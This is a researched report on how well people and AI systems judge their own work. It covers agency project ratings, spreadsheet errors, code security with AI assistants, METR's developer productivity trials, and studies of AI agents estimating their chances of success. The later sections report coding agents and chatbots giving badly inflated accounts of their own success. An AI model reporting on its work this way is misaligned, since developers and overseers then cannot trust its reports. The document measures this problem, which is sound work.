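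A small difference wouldn't prove that the ratings were right, because the reviewers depend on what the staff wrote. They can notice an unsupported claim, but they are unlikely to find a problem that the report leaves out. The evaluators also carry out full evaluations of some projects, and those ratings replace the ones from the desk review, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Project Ratings*.

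Staff and evaluators also judge a project against its own objectives. If the objective was to give more people access to schooling, for example, both can call the project a success without evidence that anyone learned more. When their ratings agree, it may only mean that the project met an easy objective.

### Honest error and strategic reporting

A reviewer can find that a report was too optimistic without learning why. The person who wrote it may have believed it, and projects that stall at "90% complete" show how easily an honest team can misjudge its progress. Proving strategic reporting would require knowing what the reporter privately thought at the time, which neither GAO nor the World Bank's evaluators measured.

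Some of the Dashboard's faults were clearly unintentional. The Department of Agriculture couldn't post its April rating because it was switching computer systems. At the Department of Health and Human Services, system and human errors delayed two updates. Old ratings can still make a group of projects look better than it is if the projects tend to get worse over time.

In 2012 GAO found that when the Department of Defense rated a project, it considered how likely the White House budget office was to review it, which has nothing to do with whether the project will work. The department rated no project red from June 2009 to March 2012. It began giving red ratings after GAO recommended that its ratings reflect the performance assessments it already had.

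The Departments of Energy and Commerce stopped classifying some supercomputers and satellite ground systems as information technology, which removed them from the Dashboard. GAO considered the systems clearly information technology, but the departments disagreed. The departments may have had administrative reasons for the change, but the public could no longer follow the projects there.

The Social Security Administration reset its projects' cost and schedule baselines every year. A project that slipped by 9% a year against each new baseline would therefore always be rated green, however late it was against its original plan. An agency might reset baselines annually just to match its budget cycle, but managers can then report accurate figures every year without their superiors seeing the accumulated delay.

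*Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base*, from the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that most staff don't regard the bank's self-evaluation systems as a source of timely, credible and comprehensive information. It also points to incentives that ratings and their validation create. Staff who know that someone will check every rating could become more careful, or they could rate high because they expect a cut. The first response would narrow the gap between staff and evaluator ratings and the second would widen it, so we can't judge how honest the staff are from the size of the gap alone.

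## Can builders tell whether what they have built works?

A manager who reports to a superior has reasons to make a project look better than it is. People who rate their own finished work for a researcher have fewer such reasons, so their mistakes are more likely to be honest. The schedule no longer matters, and they only have to judge whether the product is correct.

### Confidence in faulty spreadsheets

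Spreadsheets suit this kind of study because a researcher can set a word problem with a known answer and check every result against it. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) describes a 1987 study in which Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced users build three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, yet on average they were "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate.

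Panko says that 63% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors, while other summaries of the experiment give 44%. The users made 17 errors in total, which is 63% of 27, so Panko may have counted errors instead of faulty spreadsheets. Even at the lower figure, 12 of the spreadsheets contained errors.

"Quite confident" was a four on a five-point scale, which is hard to compare with an error rate, so Panko asked 80 business students for a probability. They built a two-year income forecast for a company, 35 of them working alone and the rest in groups of three, and then estimated the chance that they had made an error.

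| Who built the spreadsheet | Average stated chance of an error | Spreadsheets with an error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student (35 spreadsheets) | 18% | 86% | 68 points |
| Three students (15 spreadsheets) | 13% | 27% | 14 points |

Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) reports that students who had built a spreadsheet gave a median estimate of only 10% for the chance that it contained an error. When Panko told the class that just 14% had got the task right and asked who thought they were among them, well over half raised their hands.

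The groups of three were better calibrated mostly because they made fewer errors. They estimated nearly the same chance of an error as the students who worked alone, but their actual error rate was 59 percentage points lower. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have found it in many other tasks. As a task gets harder, people's accuracy falls much more than their confidence does.

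People may also fail to appreciate how small risks add up. In a second experiment, with 55 students, the average estimate for the chance of an error in any one cell was 12.5%. If each cell independently has a chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in a spreadsheet with $N$ cells is

$$1-(1-e)^N.$$

One of the tasks needed 42 cells, so the students' estimated error rate of 12.5% per cell would give a 99.6% chance of at least one error in the spreadsheet. Yet after finishing, they put the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet at 38% on average. They were probably too pessimistic about single cells, since Panko puts the usual error rate for complex mental work at 2 to 5%. But even at 2% per cell, 57% of 42-cell spreadsheets would contain an error.

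Before they started building, the same students had put the chance of an error at 49%. Panko attributes their growing confidence to catching some errors along the way, which they took as a sign of skill. Similarly, he says that people who check whether their results seem reasonable feel that they are good at finding errors if they find one, and conclude that there are none if they don't.

People who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell catch only about half the errors. If 86% of spreadsheets contain one error and a check has a 50% chance of finding it, a spreadsheet that passes the check still has about a 75% chance of being wrong.

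Panko also tested whether a warning would help. He told 28 of the 55 students how often earlier students had got each of their two tasks wrong (80% and 40%). Of the students he warned, 7 (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with 2 of the other 27 (7%). With so few students, the difference could be due to chance.

The warned students also seem to have judged their work more realistically. After building, they estimated a 43% chance of an error per spreadsheet, which implies about a 68% chance of at least one error in two spreadsheets, and the actual figure was 75%. The other students estimated 31%, which implies 52%, and the actual figure was 93%. Panko compares the estimates for one spreadsheet directly with the results for two, which makes both groups look more overconfident than they were.

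### Tests chosen to succeed

Builders who test their work can still reach the wrong conclusion if they mainly try cases that ought to work. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) calls this a positive test strategy, which means choosing tests likely to support a belief over tests that might refute it. The paper reports substantial evidence of the strategy from two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. In related experiments, testers ran about four tests meant to show that a program works for every one that challenged it. Greater expertise and a more complete specification seemed to reduce the imbalance but didn't remove it.

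*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) includes a programming task that shows how a faulty program can pass such tests. Participants had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". One participant accepted an AI assistant's code, which rejected any path that didn't start with "/safedir". The table lists four requests someone might use to test this code.

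| Requested file | Where the file is | What the code does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Inside the folder | Opens it | Yes |
| /private/diary.txt | Outside | Refuses | Yes |
| /safedir/../private/diary.txt | Outside | Opens it | No |
| /safedir-old/notes.txt | Outside | Opens it | No |

Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so the third request leads to the same diary as the second. A builder who tried only the first two requests would have tested one allowed file and one forbidden file, and could reasonably think that was enough.

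Starting with positive tests makes sense, since a program that can't open an ordinary file is useless. But a programmer who thinks of the two dots will usually write code to handle them, so the cases missing from her tests tend to be the ones missing from her program. Another participant in the study tested a function that adds commas to large numbers, but the tests didn't reveal that the function reserved too little memory for its result.

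### Security ratings with and without an AI assistant

Security faults are easy to miss because a program can do everything its user wants until somebody attacks it. Perry and colleagues gave 33 participants an AI assistant that used OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code, while 14 others worked without one. Most of the 47 participants were students.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
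|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | 21% | 14% |

The participants with the assistant produced a smaller share of secure answers than those without it on four of the five tasks. Yet on all five, they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs.

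Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points in that group's results. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect on security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Participants with secure answers also trusted the assistant less than those with insecure answers, but on the message-signing task this comparison rests on the one person with the assistant who wrote a secure answer.

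Other early experiments had mixed results on whether AI assistants make code less secure. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 58 students wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and those with the assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. In another, with 25 participants, people who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote more secure code on the harder problem.

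Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers, who built part of a website using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They checked the 138 working solutions for five common weaknesses. On average, developers without AI avoided 1.8 of the five, those using the free version avoided 2.1 and those using the paid version avoided 2.3. The differences could be due to chance, but they are in the opposite direction from Perry's result.

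All three groups thought their code was fairly secure. Their average ratings ranged only from 5.2 to 5.5, apparently out of 7, so the developers who used Gemini were not noticeably more overconfident than the others.

In every group, more than 90% of the solutions were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command. Only four developers reported guarding against it, and nobody mentioned having trouble with it. The developers presumably rated their solutions' security against the threats they had thought of.

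*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers, who each did one task with Copilot and another without it. They knew their code would be judged on security as well as on whether it worked. None of the solutions was fully secure, but developers acknowledged this for only 8 of the 44 tasks they did unaided and 3 of the 44 they did with Copilot. The difference is in the same direction as Perry's, but it isn't statistically significant.

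This was a demanding standard, because a solution failed if it had one recognised fault, and some faults appeared in every solution to a task. Since no solution passed, the results can't show whether the developers could have told secure code from insecure code.

Copilot helped developers get their code running. On the harder task, 20 of 22 wrote a working program with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Once their code runs, developers may see less reason to keep looking for faults. Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received several recommendations and stopped without fixing the faults. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and coding sessions with 15 engineers, reports that AI assistants leave out security measures unless someone asks for them.

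The newer experiments support Perry's finding that developers overrate the security of their code. They don't confirm that an AI assistant makes the overconfidence worse or the code less secure. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, released in 2024, so results with a current assistant could differ.

### Does skill help?

More experienced builders do only slightly better work. Jost and colleagues found that developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but the correlation was only 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. Security experience made no clear difference. Developers with it avoided 1.95 of the five weaknesses on average, compared with 2.20 for those without it.

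Experience made no clear difference to spreadsheet errors. Panko describes a simple task on which 35% of spreadsheets contained errors, both among undergraduates and among business graduate students with little experience. Among graduate students with at least 250 hours of experience, 24% did. That group had only 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Building something and judging whether it works are also separate skills. Someone who has never heard of a security weakness can't notice that her code has it, so the least able builders are plausibly also the most overconfident. This idea is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. The usual evidence for it comes from grouping people by test score and comparing each group's scores with its self-ratings.

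The statistical objection is that sorting people this way can produce the pattern by itself. Suppose 1,000 equally able builders write ten programs each, every program has a 50% chance of working, and every builder expects six to work. By chance, about 170 builders will have three or fewer working programs. They will average 2.6 and look overconfident by 3.4. About 170 others will have seven or more, average 7.4, and look underconfident by 1.4.

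If everyone then writes ten more programs, both groups will average five and be overconfident by one. Their scores move back towards the average because luck had separated them, an effect called regression to the mean. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring skill on one set of tasks and overconfidence on another.

Low scorers can overrate themselves most even when luck plays no part. If self-ratings rise by $b$ points for each extra point of actual score, rating minus score changes by $b-1$ points. Whenever $b$ is less than 1, people with lower scores will be more overconfident. For example, if everybody gave the same rating, the lowest scorers would overrate themselves most, although they would be no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. To show that low scorers are especially poor judges, a study would have to find that their ratings follow their scores less closely than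 other people's do.

This objection doesn't undermine the finding of overall overconfidence in the spreadsheet and security experiments, because the averages include every participant. Mousavi and colleagues also avoided the problem when they grouped developers by experience instead of result. Less experienced developers had less accurate beliefs about their code's security, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

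Experience may improve people's judgement mainly when they find out how their work turned out. Panko cites research in which expert bridge players, who analyse the result of each hand, were well calibrated. Blackjack dealers, who also see many hands but have no need to analyse them, were no better calibrated at blackjack than lay people. Spreadsheet builders rarely test their finished work, so they can practise for years without learning how often they are wrong.

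## Do developers know how much faster AI tools make them?

A developer can't directly check how much time an AI tool saved her, because she does each task only once, either with the tool or without it. Researchers can estimate the saving by randomly choosing which tasks she may use AI for, then comparing the average times with and without that permission.

### METR's randomised trial

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment of this kind between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. One of the developers,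 Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript.

Each developer listed real jobs they wanted to do for the project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and was asked to split up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each job, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When they finished, they submitted the work to the project, usually for another developer to review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and recorded the total time.

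One job was to fix a function that splits text into sentences, because it counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected to need an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the job to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

The table converts the trial's results into minutes, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

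| Where the figure comes from | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecasts by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 80 |
| Measured times | 119 |

The developers' forecast of a 24% saving comes from the pairs of times they gave for each job before the coin flip. Their later estimate of 20% comes from a survey at the end of the study, which asked each of them how much AI had affected their time overall. The measured effect is

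$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI ruled out}} - 1.$$

Dividing the raw averages gives a slowdown of 34%. But the 136 jobs with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder than the other 110, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. Becker and colleagues used a regression to adjust for this difference, which reduced the estimate to 19%.

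The developers could usually predict which jobs would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it.

The developers had also recorded the times that contradicted their estimates. But each developer did only eight or nine tasks with AI on average and about seven without. These were too few, and varied too much in size, for anyone to notice a 19% difference. The slowdown became visible only when METR pooled the records.

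Screen recordings suggest another reason why the developers felt faster. With AI allowed, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking what it produced. Some said working with AI took less effort. If people judge time partly by effort, easier work could feel faster, but the trial didn't test this.

### What sixteen developers can establish

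METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, meaning that effects in this range are reasonably compatible with the data. AI may therefore have slowed these developers only slightly. It is more certain that they misjudged its effect, because even if AI had added only 2% to their time, their belief that it had saved them 20% would have been off by 22 percentage points.

The developers reported their own times, but they believed that AI had saved them time, so any bias in their reports would probably have made AI look faster than it was. Becker and colleagues also compared the reports with screen recordings, and left jobs out of their analysis of activities if the two differed by more than 20%.

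Inexperience with the tools is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The extra time may also have gone into more thorough work. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though the code may just have been wordier.

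Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well and worked on large, complicated code. The AI was unreliable, so they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. The sample is too small to separate these causes properly. Several would matter much less to someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say AI may well speed up such work.

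They also expected more reliable models to change the result. The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown it found does not measure the effect of the tools developers use now.

### Why the second experiment failed

In August 2025, METR began a similar experiment to update the figure. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. METR published the estimates in February 2026 with a warning that they were unreliable.

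| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with either a large saving or a small slowdown. METR was more worried about who took part, because more developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Those developers were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first trial, so the lower rate may also have driven some of them away.

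Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI, and that AI cuts four of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the rest. AI reduces her total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers seven tasks and AI reduces the total from 70 hours to 62, a measured saving of 11%, even though she has recorded every hour honestly.

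Working with several AI agents at once makes it hard even to define how long a task takes. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then take 20 minutes to check the result. The task took 30 minutes of her attention but 80 minutes from start to finish. If it would have taken her an hour by hand, the agent halved the time she spent working on it but lengthened the total time by a third.

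METR thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is likely, because most of the known problems make the measured savings too small. But METR also based its view on conversations with developers, whose impressions were wrong in the first trial. Their reluctance to give up AI is better evidence that they value it than that it saves them time. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which could be a complaint about effort as much as speed.

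METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can withhold any. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, but that would deter even more of the most enthusiastic AI users.

### A survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median answer, published in May, was that AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

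These answers can both be right. Suppose a researcher used to fill a 40-hour week with necessary tasks. AI lets her finish them in 30 hours, and she spends the other ten building a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so she can truthfully say that she works three times as fast. But she is only a third faster on her necessary tasks, and she would never have built the dashboard by hand because it wasn't worth 80 hours.

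METR prefers the question about value because it is closer to what employers and forecasters want to know, but it is harder to answer. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, 59% of respondents said that the week's tasks had produced experiments and learning with no tangible value yet, which suggests that work like the dashboard may be common. Asked for the agent's main benefit, 31% named speed on their usual tasks and 30% named work in unfamiliar code or technologies. Someone working in an unfamiliar programming language has little basis for guessing how long the job would have taken without the agent.

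METR had other reasons to doubt the size of the gains in its own survey. Its staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. They may also have lowered them too much, or AI may help less with their work.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Two others made claims that didn't fit what METR knew about the tools. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity rather than value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

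The sample also has problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents were contacts of its staff. METR removed ten people whose answers were inconsistent or impossible, but this could miss people who were consistently wrong.

The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. If value had risen in step with speed, that would correspond to a time saving of 23%, close to what the developers in the first trial believed they were saving in roughly the same months, when AI was slowing them down. The survey shows that 1.3 was a normal estimate at the time, but it doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong too, because it covered different people and asked about value.

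By March 2026 the estimate had risen to two times. The tools had improved as well, so the error could have grown, shrunk or disappeared. METR knew of only one study that had compared developers' estimates of their time savings with the same developers' measured savings, its own trial from early 2025. The size of the current error is therefore unknown.

### More code, but few more releases

A developer can also be right about her own speed and still misjudge how much more work gets finished, because saving her time may create work for someone else. Respondents to the survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* estimated how many hours their own tool had saved or added, an estimate that excludes the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material.

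Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table uses the paper's May 2026 version and gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

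| What the developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak link" model, in which people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, measures how easily more code can make up for limited human effort. If $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human effort and the two have equal weight (a simplification chosen here), output at one stage is

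$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the same people still have to deal with it.

People may adopt a tool just when they are starting a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect. To limit this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same comparison for coding tools without AI. Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work, since each one might now contain more. But the researchers found that, in four app marketplaces including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps had grown while total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The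 extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data do not cover software that companies write for internal use.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied companies instead of individuals, using records from Jellyfish, a firm that sells software for tracking engineers' work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, their data cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies adopted AI agents, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests rose 23%. There was no statistically significant change in the rate at which companies closed tasks and larger product features.

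Chen and Stratton attribute this to code review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a change to merging it into the product rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each change. Companies also moved people into reviewing, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%.

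The lack of a significant change in completed tasks doesn't rule out a small increase. Chen and Stratton also caution that adoption is recent and that many companies are still working out how to use agents, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Discussing an earlier version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that engineers might be spending the time they save on testing or tidying up old code, which wouldn't count as new features. Jellyfish sells tools to companies that want to see a return on AI, so it has a reason to look for hidden benefits, but the suggestion is plausible.

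Reviewers can also respond to the extra code by checking it less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output, measured in pull requests, by using AI. They reached the target ten months later. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated tools reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company hadn't assigned AI at random, so other factors may have contributed to the increase in output. Even if AI caused the whole increase, a merged change is weaker evidence of finished work when nobody has looked at it closely.

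### When AI companies measure their own speed-up

AI companies want to know how much their models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Much of the published evidence comes from their own staff. METR notes that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which describe how the company tested each model, used surveys of fewer than 20 people. The card for Claude Mythos used a poll of 130 people.

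METR suspects that people who answer such surveys count the time all their AI-assisted work would have taken by hand, including work they would otherwise have skipped, like the dashboard. It recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the engineers.

Anthropic has also published an index of how far its models have automated its research, but the models rated the work. A model that misses a flaw when doing research could miss it again when rating the work. In its September 2026 system card, the company reported no sustained doubling of its pace.

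Even with a high score on such an index, research might speed up only modestly. If models did half of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the other half, research would go twice as fast. If models did less than half, or people spent time checking the models' work, the speedup would be smaller.

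## Can an AI agent estimate its own chance of success?

Before giving an AI agent a task, a developer can ask it how likely it is to succeed. If these estimates were accurate, she could do the doubtful tasks herself and check the doubtful results most carefully. Kaddour and colleagues tested their accuracy on 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from real software projects. A solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files, and tests determine whether it works.

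GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. Before the work, the second agent could read the task and the project's code but couldn't run or change anything, because it might then have started its own solution and judged that instead. During the work, it read the first agent's trajectory at the quarter, halfway and three-quarter marks. Afterwards, it read the finished patch (the code changes) and could explore the changed project, but it couldn't run the tests.

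| Model | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The agents' average estimates after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

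Forecasting each model's overall success rate for every task would have been more accurate than using the agents' estimates after the work. The Brier scores for this forecast would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, compared with 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36 for the agents' estimates. The comparison slightly favors the forecast because nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but a record of earlier tasks would give a rough estimate.

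Asking all three models beforehand wouldn't have helped either. They predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Does seeing the patch help?

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterward, even though the agent could then read the finished patch. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini.

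Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer, whereas an agent without a patch has to think about what makes the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before seeing a patch, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting, which would be hard to know without looking it up. After reading the patch, it thought the logic seemed sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

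This may well happen often, but the difference in AUROC is too small to prove it. GPT had only 35 successes, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. If the errors in the two figures were independent, it would take roughly 2,000 tasks to distinguish a gap of 0.04 from chance. The difference went in this direction for all three models, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if their results were independent, and they weren't, because the models worked on the same tasks.

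The safer conclusion is that the agents were poor at finding bad patches even when given the patch. The intervals after the work reach only 0.70 for GPT and 0.67 for Claude.

### Confidence during the work

GPT's confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of its tasks, and Claude's fell in 97%. Throughout the work, the average estimates for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed stayed within five percentage points of each other, so falling confidence would have been little help to a developer who wanted to save money by stopping failing runs early.

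By the three-quarter mark, Claude's average confidence had dropped to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%, but its AUROC was only 0.52. Its confidence had fallen further on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A developer who stopped the runs where confidence fell most would probably have stopped a larger share of the successes than of the failures, although most of the stopped runs would have been failures because most runs failed. Gemini did somewhat better at telling successes from failures, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the quarter mark to 0.64 at the halfway mark and stayed there.

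Claude's average estimate then rose from 17% back to 61% once the second agent saw the finished patch. The last quarter of the work can't have improved the odds that much, since only 27% of the patches succeeded. The estimates probably differed because the agent read a record full of false starts during the work, with instructions to look for signs of confusion, but read a tidy patch afterwards.

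*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that confidence could also rise during the work. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another collection of real programming jobs. Each model estimated its chance of success after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

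The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Their estimates therefore distinguished successes from failures best in the early steps, before confidence on the failed tasks caught up. A developer using these models' estimates to decide whether to stop a run would have done better to ask for them early than late.

For four of the ten models, estimates made after submitting the answer separated successes from failures significantly better than estimates made after the first tool call. This is some evidence against the idea that estimates are better before the work than after it, from a study with five times as many tasks as Kaddour's. The two studies used different models and different ways of asking for estimates, so the best time to ask may depend on the agent.

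### Do models favour their own patches?

If a model recognizes and favors its own style, an agent running on the same model would be a biased reviewer. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having GPT and Gemini each judge its own patches and the other's, but the sample was only 25.

| Who estimated | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. The simplest explanation is that both judged GPT's patches to be better, rather than that GPT favoured its own. This is plausible because GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. Gemini also gave both sets of patches higher ratings than GPT did. All four average ratings are far above the models' success rates, so favouritism can't be the main reason for the overconfidence.

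### Learning from failure

Developers usually find out eventually whether an agent's work was good, and could tell the agent. Barkan and colleagues tested whether this feedback would help by offering models a series of nine paid contracts. Each contract was a short programming task that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve. The model could see all its earlier results when it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding or lost $1 for failing.

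If the chance of success is $p$, the expected profit from accepting a contract is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so accepting pays only when $p$ is above one half. A model that accepts everything breaks even on average. Suppose instead that it accepts only the half of the contracts it rates highest, and that it can solve 60% of those. It then earns an average of 10 cents per contract offered. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents. An overconfident model can have some ability to spot the better contracts and still earn nothing from it, because it expects to succeed at all of them.

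Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved much like the model in this example. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost nothing. Most of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make more money, mainly by declining more often.

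Even these models kept giving average estimates above 50% after failing about half the time. They declined more contracts mostly because they were risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence changed many decisions. Their choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. That is a good reason to take those probabilities seriously, since they predicted what the models did.

### People and chatbots after the same task

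Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers asked people and chatbots to answer trivia questions, predict football results and Academy Awards, and identify hand-drawn sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after the tasks. They did about equally well, and both expected to do better than they did.

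People and chatbots differed in how they estimated their scores after the task. In Cash's example, a typical person expects 18 correct answers, gets 15 and then guesses 16. The chatbots didn't adjust in this way and, if anything, became more overconfident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches on average. It identified 0.93 and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40.

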